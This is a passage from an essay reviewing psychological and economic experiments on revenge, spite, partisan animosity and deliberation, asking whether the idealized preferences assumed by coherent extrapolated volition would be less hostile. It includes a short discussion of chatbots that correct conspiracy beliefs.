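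Moral condemnation is harder to remove. According to Brewer, large groups tend to treat their own customs as moral law and may then despise outsiders who live differently. Contempt mostly makes people keep away, so groups have sometimes despised each other for long periods without fighting. But the prospect of living close together can turn contempt into hatred and even lead to "ethnic cleansing". Brewer also argues that giving two groups a common goal can increase hostility, because they have to rely on people they don't trust. Both claims are a problem for Yudkowsky's hope that people would become kinder by growing up farther together, though experiments on contact between groups test that hope better than her argument does.

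Condemnation may not survive idealization if it rests on a false story or breaks the person's own rules. But a person can condemn a group for what its members really believe or do, by a standard he would keep after long reflection. For example, one of the German students could read the NPD's entire programme, talk to its supporters for a year and still want them to lose the €20.

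## Correcting false beliefs and biases

Of the four operations, giving people more knowledge is the easiest to imitate, because a researcher can tell someone a fact and see what changes. The fact may change the person's beliefs, feelings towards someone else, or willingness to harm them, and any of these can change without the others. The man whose barn burned down might accept that lightning started the fire but still dislike his neighbour. Or he might come to like his neighbour again but still want him punished for poisoning the dog. Willingness to harm matters most here, but researchers more often measure beliefs and feelings, because a short questionnaire is enough.

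### Whether revenge makes people feel better

Many people who want revenge expect to feel better once they have it. If that is their only reason and they are wrong, they should lose interest when they learn the truth.

Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert tested the expectation in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008). Students played an investment game with three partners who were secretly simulated by a computer program. One partner urged everyone to cooperate and then kept her own money in every later round. She finished with $5.59, while the participants averaged $2.51. Fifteen students could then pay to reduce her earnings, and fourteen did.

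Afterwards these fifteen rated their mood at 3.52 on average on a seven-point scale. Another fifteen, who never heard that punishment was possible, rated theirs at 4.79. A third group of fifteen, who only imagined punishing her, predicted a mood of 4.53. Ten minutes later the punishers were still thinking about her more than the non-punishers were, which Carlsmith and his co-authors think helped keep their mood low. In a further experiment, students who saw another player punish her felt neither better nor worse than students who saw no punishment.

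These groups were very small, and the punishers had spent their own money, which may have annoyed them. The comparison group didn't know about the punishment option, so we can't tell how people feel when they pass up a chance for revenge. Other evidence points the other way. In a study by Arlene Stillwell and colleagues, described in In-Mind, people who did not take revenge after a provocation felt angrier. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review, reports that two of three studies of crime victims linked harsher sentences to weaker feelings of revenge, while the third found no link several years after the trial. We can therefore say that revenge sometimes disappoints people, but not that it always does.

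Carlsmith and his co-authors didn't test whether people lose the desire when they learn this. They describe an earlier experiment by Brad Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Colleen Phillips that comes closer. It made participants angry and then let them retaliate. Those who believed that venting anger improves one's mood retaliated more than those who didn't, but this difference disappeared when participants thought they had taken a pill that would freeze their mood for a while. So some of the believers' aggression was meant to cheer themselves up, and they dropped it when they thought it could no longer work. But they still retaliated as much as the sceptics, who had some other reason to do so.

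People may also know more about the emotional rewards of revenge than this research suggests. *Developing conceptions of forgiveness across the lifespan* reports how likely children, adolescents and adults thought a victim was to feel good after various responses to a wrong. On a scale where negative numbers mean "unlikely", forgiving averaged 0.71, punishing −0.72 and doing nothing −1.05. If people expect forgiveness to feel better than punishment, at least for someone else, many of those who choose punishment presumably want something other than to feel good.

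The woman whose brother was murdered could believe that the murderer's execution would leave her miserable and still want it, much as people attend funerals they know will upset them. Someone who wants revenge for the pleasure of it might conclude from the students who only watched that delivering the punishment himself would spoil his mood, and ask somebody else to do it. He would then be less willing to do harm himself but just as keen for his enemy to suffer.

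### Marshall's informed citizens

Some supporters of harsh punishment want it because they think it prevents crime, and researchers can test what happens when they learn that it doesn't. The idea comes from Justice Thurgood Marshall's separate opinion in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the case in which the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. Marshall argued that the penalty was unconstitutional partly because Americans would reject it if they knew the facts. Polls showed that many supported it, but he thought that only their informed opinion counted. This is a modest form of idealization because it changes only what people know.

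Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* lists three predictions that researchers have drawn from Marshall's opinion. People who know more about the death penalty should support it less. Giving people information should turn them against it. But information should have no effect on people who support it for retributive reasons. Marshall didn't expect this last group to be a serious obstacle, because he could not believe that Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance".

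Researchers have published almost 30 tests. In an early one, *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (Vidmar and Sarat, 1976), adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, read short essays. Support for the death penalty fell among people who read that it deters murder no better than prison does, but strongly retributive people were harder to persuade. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) tested the effect of much more information, a college course on the subject. Most students had known little beforehand. After the course, a majority opposed the death penalty on some measures but not others, and knowledge had little effect on students who supported it for retribution.

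The change also seems to have been temporary. When Bohm and two other colleagues questioned former students two or three years later, the students had moved most of the way back to their original opinions. They may have forgotten the facts, or they may have remembered them but returned to friends and newspapers that favoured executions. Only the second explanation would be a problem for idealization, since an idealized person doesn't forget what he has learned.

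The resistance of retributive supporters is easier to explain. They think murderers deserve to die whether or not executions deter anyone, so a lecture on deterrence doesn't correct any belief their support depends on. As more people learn the facts, those who supported executions as a deterrent should drop out. Marshall's informed public would therefore include fewer supporters of executions, and a larger share of them would be retributive.

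A retributivist cares about guilt, so learning how often courts condemn innocent people should trouble him, and it is a better test of whether facts can move him than a lecture on deterrence. Eric Lambert and Alan Clarke gave students an essay about innocent people on death row and found that it reduced support for the death penalty more than an essay on deterrence did. Someone who changes his mind for this reason no longer trusts the courts with executions, but he may still want the guilty to die.

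### Blame without free will

Facts about human freedom could undermine retributive desires more directly. If a murderer's brain and upbringing made it impossible for him to act otherwise, a retributivist may doubt that he deserves to suffer at all.

In 2014 Azim Shariff and co-authors reported four studies suggesting that people become less retributive when their belief in free will weakens. In one, some students read a passage arguing that free will is an illusion, while others read about something else. All then read about a man who had beaten someone to death. Treatment would make him harmless, and keeping him in prison longer would not deter anyone else, so the students had no practical reason to recommend a long sentence. Those who had read the passage against free will recommended about five years on average, and the others about ten. In another study, students who took a neuroscience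 course also became less retributive.

Later researchers have mostly failed to find such effects. In one of the studies in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) tried six ways of undermining belief in free will, and none changed how much people blamed wrongdoers. Genschow and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of which were unpublished. Participants who read arguments against free will believed in it less afterward, but the researchers found no evidence that this changed anything else, including how they punished. Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues also weakened professional judges' belief in free will, without changing the sentences the judges recommended.

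One explanation is that these texts produce only shallow doubt. A judge who gives a lower rating on a questionnaire after ten minutes of reading has not spent years working out what follows from determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything we do. Full idealization might make his doubt much deeper.

Monroe and his co-authors suggest a different explanation. In their studies, general doubts about free will did not affect blame, but whether the particular wrongdoer seemed able to choose affected it a great deal. People readily excuse a man who hits someone during a seizure, but not one who planned the attack for a week, even if they accept that his planning also had causes. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, defend this attitude and think that responsibility is consistent with determinism. If compatibilists are right, someone could learn everything about the causes of a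 murder and still be justified in blaming the murderer. An idealizer would have to settle whether they are right before treating a loss of belief in free will as a correction.

In nearly all this research, the punishment was imaginary. An exception is *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, in which participants took turns giving each other real electric shocks. In a control group, those who had received more shocks gave more back. Participants who had first read a text arguing against free will did the same, although the relationship was slightly weaker (0.77 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.95). With only about ten people in each of these groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

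Learning how people came to hold their opinions can also soften hostility toward their group, at least in how others feel about it. In the experiments reported in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, American Democrats and Republicans read about how one supporter of the other party had formed his opinions, and were told that everyone else in his party also had a formative history. This reduced their animosity toward the party as a whole. A determined opponent could still accept the whole story as an explanation of how these people became so bad.

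### False beliefs about the other side

Hostility toward a group often includes beliefs about what its members want to do to us, and surveys can show when these beliefs are false. American partisans, for instance, greatly overestimate how many supporters of the other party approve of political violence. Joseph Mernyk and co-authors (2022) told some partisans the true figures. This reduced their own support for violence in an experiment with 4,741 people, and in a smaller experiment the effect was still there 26 days later.

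The result fits the earlier finding that many players of destruction games attack because they expect to be attacked. Someone who supports violence only in self-defence has less reason to support it once he learns that the other side is mostly peaceful. But, as with the burned barn, learning the truth has this effect only if the truth is reassuring.

Learning what opponents really think isn't always reassuring. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports that people who read partisan news from the opposing camp became colder toward those who disagreed with them on several particular issues, including immigration, though not toward the other party or ideology. Perhaps they had previously assumed that such people were merely confused.

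Emile Bruneau, Nour Kteily and Aida Urbiola (2020) corrected an inconsistency rather than a factual mistake. Many non-Muslims in Spain held Muslims in general partly responsible for terrorist attacks by individual Muslims, but didn't hold themselves responsible for attacks by members of their own group. Bruneau and his co-authors asked them about both kinds of case, so that they noticed the double standard. Participants then blamed Muslims less and expressed less hostility toward them. The difference was still measurable a year later, which is true of few other treatments.

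The effect may have lasted because participants discovered that they were breaking a rule of their own. They already thought collective blame was unfair when they were the ones facing it. Harriet's sadism would be easier to remove if it conflicted with something she believed as firmly as that. But consistency doesn't guarantee kindness, since a consistent person could hold all Muslims responsible for one bomber and all Spaniards responsible for another. The researchers measured what people said about Muslims and about policies toward them, so we don't know whether participants would also have been less willing to harm a Muslim stranger.

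### Biases people don't know they have

A person may also be hostile without realizing it, like the campaigner in the Arbital entry who didn't know how bitter he felt about green shoes. Psychologists have tried to measure such attitudes with timed sorting tasks. In the best-known task, people press keys to sort faces and words. If someone is faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant words, psychologists infer an "implicit" preference for white people.

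Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine brief treatments that had reduced this preference, using more than 6,000 students. In one, participants imagined a vivid story in which a white man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. All nine worked immediately, but none of the effects remained when the researchers tested students again several hours to several days later.

Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit measures, with 87,418 participants. The average changes were small, and when a treatment did change people's scores, it did not seem to change what they said or did as a result. A lower score may mean only that someone has become quicker at a sorting task.

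We can't conclude much about cruelty from this, because a slow response to a face is very different from a desire to hurt anyone. But it does count against the idea that hidden associations drive people's behaviour and that removing them through training will improve it. The Arbital campaigner, by contrast, sees his bitterness and decides he doesn't want to act on it. Bias training often skips that decision and tries to change the association itself, whether or not the person has any view about keeping it.

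### Liking opponents more and harming them less

Researchers usually test one treatment at a time, on different people and with different questions, so it is hard to tell which treatments work best. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) tested the 25 most promising of 252 proposals in a single study of 32,059 American partisans. Participants said, among other things, how warmly they felt toward the other party, how they would divide 50 cents with one of its supporters, and whether it would be justified for their own side to use violence.

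Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced animosity. On average it fell by 5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to reverse about eight years of its recent increase in the United States. Without treatment, people gave a supporter of the other party 17.6 of the 50 cents, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents on average. The two best treatments reduced animosity by more than 10 points. One was a video of British people with opposing opinions getting to know each other. The other was a text about how most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of conflict. Corrections about policy did less. Learning that the two parties agree on many issues, for example, reduced animosity by 3.4 points.

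Support for violence started low, at 10.8 on the same scale, and only five treatments reduced it. The most effective was a video in which Democrats and Republicans learn that the other side is less extreme and dehumanizes them less than they had thought. It lowered support for violence by 2.8 points, about a quarter of the starting level. Telling people how few of their opponents support undemocratic actions lowered it by 1.6 points.

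Treatments that made people like their opponents more were no better than others at reducing their support for violence. Across the 25 treatments, the correlation between the effect on liking and the effect on support for violence was −0.02, while academics who work on polarization had predicted 0.46. Few of the treatments changed support for violence much, so the study could have missed a weak relationship by chance, but it should have detected a strong one. This is a good reason not to assume that when people's feelings change, their willingness to harm changes too.

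One treatment reduced support for undemocratic practices but increased support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. Participants watched scenes of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, followed by footage of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that these Republicans may have seen the attack as a legitimate protest. The treatment's effect on support for violence may therefore have depended on how viewers interpreted the attack.

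Questions about violence are usually about hypothetical acts. Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, measured a smaller but real harm. In their "nastiness game", run shortly before the 2024 presidential election, one player could keep $2.50 or entrust it to another. If the first player entrusted it, the second decided whether the first got $3.75 or nothing. The second player kept the $2.50 either way, so leaving the first with nothing brought no benefit. Only 8.1% of participants did this to a supporter of their own party, but 34% did it to a supporter of the other party.

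Most people who left an opponent with nothing had no qualms about it. When Fetchenhauer and colleagues asked them how they *should* treat him, the most common answer was the most hostile one available. Like the German students who took money from supporters of the far right, they seem to have thought he deserved it.

The researchers then showed about half of a new group of participants the video of the British people, which had worked so well in the larger study. Those who saw it liked their opponents slightly more, averaging 3.11 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.92 for those who didn't. They were also less likely to leave an opponent with nothing: 21.9% did so, compared with 28.5% of those who didn't see the video.

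Fetchenhauer and colleagues stress that the video did not significantly reduce discrimination, by which they mean harming an opponent while treating a fellow partisan well (*p* = 0.075). That measure is the right one for testing whether people treat the parties equally. For our question, the drop in the number of people who harmed an opponent matters more, and it was statistically significant. The video improved feelings only a little, but it did prevent some harm. Still, more than a fifth of the viewers took away a stranger's money without gaining anything from it, and a second viewing seems unlikely to change their behavior.

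### Why the effects fade

Voelkel and colleagues retested some of their participants two weeks later. For the successful treatments they retested, about 32% of the effect on animosity and about 53% of the effect on support for violence remained. Six of the ten treatments retested for animosity still reduced it significantly, but only one of the ten retested effects on support for violence and for undemocratic practices lasted.

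Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, found much the same in a wider survey of the evidence. They pooled the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies, including corrections of false beliefs, conversations with opponents and appeals for civility by politicians. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. They then ran two large experiments to test whether more treatment would work better. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, giving about 3,500 people several treatments in one sitting didn't help, and neither did repeating treatments with more than 5,000 people.

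This weakens the hope that more corrections of this kind would keep lowering hostility until none is left. If one correction lowers hostility by 5 points and five corrections also lower it by about 5, we can't estimate the effect of fifty years of correction by multiplying the effect of an hour. The treatments may all have removed the same superficial part of the hostility, such as the stereotype that comes to mind when a survey mentions the other party, and left anything deeper in place.

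However, the fading has at least two possible causes. Westwood blames political and media systems that reward outrage. On his account, people leave the experiment and encounter new reasons to be angry, many of them exaggerated or false. An idealized person would learn which of these were false, so his hostility might stay lower. The other possibility is that people keep the corrected belief but become hostile again anyway. In that case, the false belief never sustained their hostility, and correcting it permanently would achieve little.

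To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure the belief and the hostility again at the same time, not just average animosity. If a Democrat still knows a month later that few Republicans support violence, and hates them as much as ever, then ignorance wasn't causing the hatred. The one-year effect that Bruneau and his co-authors found in Spain shows that fading isn't inevitable, but it is a single result that others need to replicate.

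### Conversations with AI

Most corrections give everybody the same fact, which may have nothing to do with why a particular person is hostile. An AI chatbot can ask that person for their reasons and respond to them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tried this with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it with a chatbot over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was just as low two months later.

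The same researchers later varied what the chatbot could do and found that the conversations stopped changing people's minds when it could not use facts and evidence. This matters because a chatbot might also change minds by flattery or persistence, which would be closer to Arbital's hypnotic pixels than to learning. Here, people seem to have changed their minds because they heard a good answer to their own argument. Many had probably never met anyone with the patience and knowledge to give them one.

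Many conspiracy theories accuse a group of people. In 2025, Costello and co-authors reported a trial, conducted in partnership with the Anti-Defamation League, with Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories. After discussing their theory with a chatbot, participants believed it less, and those who had disliked Jews felt somewhat more favourable toward them. Some of the improvement remained a month later.

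This is encouraging because the feeling changed along with the belief, although the chatbot had argued only about the belief. It suggests that for some participants the accusation had helped sustain their dislike. Others may have hated Jews first and adopted the theory because it gave them a respectable reason. They would then behave like Fred, who looks for another excuse when the first one fails. A longer trial could distinguish the two groups by checking who had picked up a new accusation a year later. It would also have to measure what participants were willing to do to a Jewish stranger, perhaps with something like the nastiness game, because a warmer answer on a questionnaire doesn't show that.

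## Thinking longer alone

When a chatbot answers someone's argument for a conspiracy theory, it gives him new facts and also makes him think, so either could have changed his mind. In Yudkowsky's second operation, the person has more time to think but learns nothing new and talks to nobody. People who advise us to sleep on an insult before answering it assume that time will make us milder. That might happen because we think the matter through, or simply because anger wears off whatever we think about.

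### Ten minutes and twenty-four hours

Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum such as €10. The other, the responder, can accept the division or reject it, in which case both get nothing. If the proposer offers €2, a responder who rejects the offer gives up €2 to make the proposer lose €8. Under the formula for spite, he will do this only if his *a* toward the proposer is below −0.25. Many people reject such offers, usually because they find them unfair.

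Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, ran the ultimatum game with 168 students in Maastricht. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. The others saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire and decided about ten minutes later. Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of €1 and 16% accepted €2. With the delay, 66% accepted €1 and 75% accepted €2.

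Only 42 responders played each version, and only some of them received low offers, so these percentages come from very few people. The responders also had little chance to think about the offer while they waited, because they were busy with questions about their favourite colour, puzzles like those in intelligence tests, or questions about social justice. Which of these they got made no significant difference. The delay probably worked by letting their anger subside.

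Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, gave people a whole day and did not keep them busy. They recruited 1,250 people online and let proposers offer either an equal split or €2 out of €10. After deciding, each responder learned that he could change his decision 24 hours later. One version paid cash. The other paid in lottery tickets worth €1 each on average, with six prizes of €500, which was a cheap way to make the stakes feel higher. The responders who were offered €2, or two tickets, decided as follows:

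| | Rejected at first | Rejected a day later | Switched to accepting | Switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 of 94 | 37 of 94 | 9 | 6 |
| Lottery tickets | 31 of 112 | 23 of 112 | 11 | 3 |

The rejection rate fell from 42.6% to 39.4% with cash and from 27.7% to 20.5% with lottery tickets. Only the fall with lottery tickets was statistically significant, and Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people think the stakes are high. But the net change was only three people with cash and eight with lottery tickets, so the difference between the versions could easily be due to chance. In both versions, most people who had rejected the offer rejected it again.

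A day's wait may have had less effect than the ten-minute wait in Maastricht because these responders had already decided, and people dislike reversing themselves. Idealization would face the same difficulty, since most people who hate someone made up their minds long ago. The six people who accepted the cash at first and rejected it a day later had learned nothing new about the proposer, but they had become less forgiving with time.

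Responders who relented had not necessarily forgiven the proposer. Nine of the eleven who relented in the lottery version said that two tickets were better than none. One responder reported thinking less about how the proposer had ripped them off and only about their own interests. People with unfair offers still recalled feeling angrier during the final decision than people with equal offers did. If a responder's *a* toward the proposer rises overnight from −0.3 to −0.2, he will now accept the €2, but he would still pay €1 to make the proposer lose €8.

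### People who stop to think

In the ultimatum game, a responder who gives up his revenge also gets some money, so we can't tell whether he has become kinder or greedier. Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015), in *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, avoided this problem by including choices in which people could harm someone without gaining or losing anything. For example, they asked 150 students in California to choose between $2 for each person and $2 for themselves with $1 for the other person. Another choice was between $2 for each person and $2 for themselves with $4 for the other person. The other person was anonymous and had done nothing to provoke them.

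The students later took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who get such questions right have usually stopped to check their first thought.

More reflective students were less spiteful. The estimated chance of leaving the other person with $1 fell from about 24% among students who got no questions right to about 4% among those who got all seven right. Nearly 80% of the higher scorers let the other person have $4, compared with about 42% of the lower scorers. General intelligence, measured separately, did not explain the difference. The results were similar but weaker among 158 students in Madrid.

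However, someone who refuses to let another person have $4 may only want them both to have the same amount. Corgnet and colleagues found that less reflective students were more likely to fit the pattern of either spite or egalitarianism. Some of the apparent spite may also have been carelessness, because a student who chooses at random will pick the nasty option half the time. In Madrid, 17 of the 85 lower scorers made choices that didn't fit any consistent set of preferences, compared with 5 of the 73 higher scorers.

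Reflective people may also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with reflection. Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, therefore varied how long people could think. Americans and Indians made similar choices online, some within five seconds and others after waiting at least fifteen. Those who had to wait made fewer spiteful choices, though the difference was not significant on a stricter measure that classed only about 9% of people as spiteful. Waiting also made people care more about the total amount of money and, on one of two measures, less about equality.

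Capraro and colleagues conclude that people's first impulse is to compare what they have with what others have, and that thinking helps them disregard the comparison. If so, thinking should most help people like Butler's envious violinist, who wants his rival to lose only because he wants to be ahead. But five seconds is barely enough to read the options, so some people in the hurried group may simply have made mistakes.

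Sadistic people, whose cruelty is harder to explain by rivalry, also seem to hold back when they think. Pfattheicher, Keller and Knezevic (2017), in *Sadism, the Intuitive System, and Antisocial Punishment in the Public Goods Game*, found that people punished cooperators more when the researchers encouraged intuitive thinking and less when the researchers inhibited it. This was particularly true of people who reported sadistic tendencies. But a sadist who stops to think may hold back because punishing costs money or is hard to justify, and still like the idea of hurting people as much as before.

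### When self-control helps people punish

So far, hostility looks like an impulse that thought restrains. But punishing may also take self-control, because it often means turning down money. Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* by interfering with a region at the front of the brain that helps people pursue a goal despite temptation.

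Fifty-two people played the responder in an ultimatum game over 20 Swiss francs. Before the game, 19 of them received fifteen minutes of magnetic pulses to the right side of the head and 17 to the left, which suppresses activity in the area underneath for some minutes afterwards. The other 16 received a sham treatment. People accepted the lowest possible offer, 4 francs, 9.3% of the time after the sham treatment, 14.7% after stimulation on the left and 44.7% after stimulation on the right. Seven of the 19 people stimulated on the right accepted every unfair offer, and nobody in the other groups did.

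The people who accepted more offers still rated an offer of 4 francs just as unfair as everyone else did, but they accepted it almost as quickly as an equal share. When a computer had generated the offers, so that there was nobody to punish, stimulation had no significant effect. Knoch and colleagues conclude that the right prefrontal region normally helps people to resist the money and act on their sense of fairness.

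This conflicts with the view that Grimm and Mengel took their own results to support, that the region restrains an angry impulse to reject. Both results make sense if rejecting an offer takes both anger and resolve. The questionnaire may have given people time to calm down, while the magnetic pulses may have left people angry but less able to turn down the money. Disrupting a small area of the brain is a crude way to study reflection, and each group had fewer than twenty people, so the magnetic-pulse result supports only the conclusion that self-control sometimes helps people punish.

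Other experiments support this conclusion. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), players given a second task to occupy their minds punished less, but they also cooperated less. *Reflectivity relates differently to pro sociality in naïve and strategic subjects* (Pancotto and Righi, 2021) found that among Italian adults who reasoned strategically, the more reflective ones did less to benefit others.

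Even the first impulse depends on the situation. In the experiment by Oechssler and colleagues, people who did badly on the bat-and-ball questions typically took 56 seconds to reject an unfair offer of cash, but 114 seconds to reject an unfair offer of lottery tickets. They seem to have wanted at first to accept the tickets, which gave them a chance of winning €500, and to have needed time to decide against it.

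Suppose an official believes that a violent man deserves prison, and the man's family offers her a bribe to drop the case. She may take it if she is tired, but if she is thinking clearly she will refuse and send him to prison. Arbital's account of extrapolated volition includes some increase in self-control, which would help her punish him and help Cohen's Mafioso resist the temptation to show mercy.

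### Brooding and stepping back

How people think about an injury may matter more than how long they think about it. In an experiment by Brad Bushman (2002), 600 students wrote essays and received insulting comments on them, supposedly from another participant. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, and others hit it while thinking about getting fit. A third group sat quietly for a couple of minutes. Afterwards, the students could blast the person with loud noise.

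Those who had thought about him were the angriest and most aggressive, and those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive. The two groups that hadn't sat quietly had both hit the bag, so the exercise can't explain why one was angrier than the other. Psychologists call this kind of thinking rumination. The person keeps going over the insult, and each repetition provokes him a little more, even though he learns nothing new.

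People can also think about an injury without reliving it. Ethan Kross, Özlem Ayduk and Walter Mischel (2005) asked people to remember a time when someone had made them very angry and consider why they had felt that way. Some replayed the event through their own eyes, while others watched it from a distance, as if it were happening to someone else. Those who took the distant view felt less angry. Dominik Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman (2012) later provoked students in the laboratory and found that this "self-distancing" made them less aggressive than students who relived the provocation or received no instructions.

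The effect of stepping back may last longer than the effect of distraction. Kross and Ayduk (2008) found that when people recalled sad memories up to a week later, those who had analysed them from a distance felt better than those who had only distracted themselves. If the same is true of anger, the Maastricht students, who had been answering questions about colours and puzzles, might have become angry again if reminded of the offer.

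An idealization that only gives someone more time to think doesn't specify which of these ways they would think. If the man whose barn burned down had the year to think that Yudkowsky imagines, he could spend it picturing the flames and his neighbour's face, and end up wanting revenge more. With the same facts and the same year, he might lose interest in revenge if he asked how the quarrel began and how it would look to a stranger.

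Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is more specific, but it may make this problem worse. He recommends picturing the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. If the relevant fact is that someone burned down your barn, this is very close to rumination.

An idealizer might therefore insist on the distant view. It is arguably better thinking, because a person who isn't furious can consider more of what happened, including his own part in it. But distance could also weaken feelings we would want to keep. A man who had beaten his son might remember the beating as if a stranger had done it, and feel less ashamed. Choosing the distant view because it reduces hostility would also assume that hostility wouldn't survive better thinking, which is what we are trying to find out.

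### Holding back and ceasing to want

Most of these experiments measured what people did, and thinking can stop a hostile act without changing the desire behind it. Suppose Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail, finds his only copy of a report on her desk. She reaches for the shredder, counts to ten and gives the report back. If she still wants him to fail, she has only controlled an impulse. Her desire has changed if she thinks about how hard he has worked and now wants him to succeed.

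Researchers could tell these cases apart by letting people think and then removing their reasons for restraint. For example, they could have given the responders who accepted €2 after a day a secret chance to cancel the proposer's €8 while keeping their own €2. Those who had accepted only because revenge was too expensive would probably cancel it, and those who no longer wanted revenge would not.

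The difference matters more for CEV than in ordinary life. A man who longs to see his neighbour beaten but never raises a hand does little harm. But an AI that acts on his wishes could carry out the beating without him ever reaching the point where he normally stops himself. The AI would have to know why he stops. If he holds back because he thinks beating people is wrong, that belief is part of what he wants, and the AI should take it into account. If he holds back only because he is afraid of prison, an AI that could protect him from prison would remove his only reason for restraint.

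## Deliberating in groups

A man who thinks alone about his neighbour, however calmly, considers only the arguments that occur to him. Yudkowsky's fourth operation adds other people, who might tell him that the neighbour has apologized, or that the neighbour also poisoned the dog. Researchers have measured people's opinions before and after group discussions of crime, immigration and rival parties, and found that some groups became milder and others harsher.

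### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to measure what people would think with more information and time, whereas an ordinary poll measures what they think now. A deliberative poll is therefore a small-scale form of idealization. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call the ideal "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones people would hold after unlimited reflection on unlimited information.

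The organizers first question a random sample of the public. They then send participants a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. People with opposing views have checked the briefing for balance. The participants meet, usually for a weekend, in randomly assigned small groups. A moderator makes sure that both sides' arguments come up, without giving an opinion. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again in private. Nobody votes or tries to reach a common decision, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without taking part in the discussions.

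The discussion seems to matter more than the briefing. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that when organizers have separated the parts of the process, people who only received information have hardly changed their opinions.

### A weekend in Dallas

Their article is about "America in One Room", a deliberative poll held in September 2019. The poll brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend, where they discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. Another 844 served as the control group.

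Before and after deliberating, participants rated each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. The control group's ratings barely changed. Ratings rose most among people with the most extreme opinions. Ten Republicans had taken an extreme position on at least 16 of the 26 most divisive proposals, and their average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. But someone who starts at 5 can't go much lower, and may give a less extreme answer the second time even without deliberating. Fishkin and his co-authors don't show how ratings changed among people with similar views in the control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise this explains.

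A gain of 13 or 14 points is large for this kind of research, though the best short treatments in the study by Voelkel and colleagues produced gains of more than 10 points on a similar scale. Participants still ended the weekend well below the neutral point of 50.

Some policy opinions changed even more. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% afterwards. No undocumented immigrants took part, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. Larry Diamond, one of the organizers, told Stanford News (2021) that "people began to see one another as human beings". That may be right, but a Republican who came to like the six Democrats in his group might have rated the whole party higher just because he had those six in mind.

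Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned the same people again in July 2020, ten months later. Their policy opinions had largely returned to where they started, with no lasting effect visible relative to the control group. Their feelings toward the other party had also reverted. But just before the 2020 election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", since participants also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. So the weekend seems to have changed how people intended to vote for at least a year, but not how much they disliked their opponents.

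Fishkin and his co-authors blame the reversion partly on a nasty campaign. They argue that the reversion does not matter if a government wants the public's advice, because what counts then is what people think while the arguments are fresh. An idealizer could likewise judge hostility by the ratings from Sunday afternoon. This would be reasonable if participants later forgot what they had heard. But if a Republican cooled toward Democrats because of something they really did in the spring of 2020, his July rating was better informed.

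### Catholics and Protestants in Omagh

In *Deliberating across Deep Divides*, Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues (2014) studied Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, who have a more violent history than American partisans. Their deliberative poll brought together a random sample of Catholic and Protestant parents in January 2007 in Omagh, where a bomb had killed 29 people less than nine years earlier. Participedia, an online catalogue of such projects, puts the number of participants at 127. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland*, it was the first such poll in a deeply divided society.

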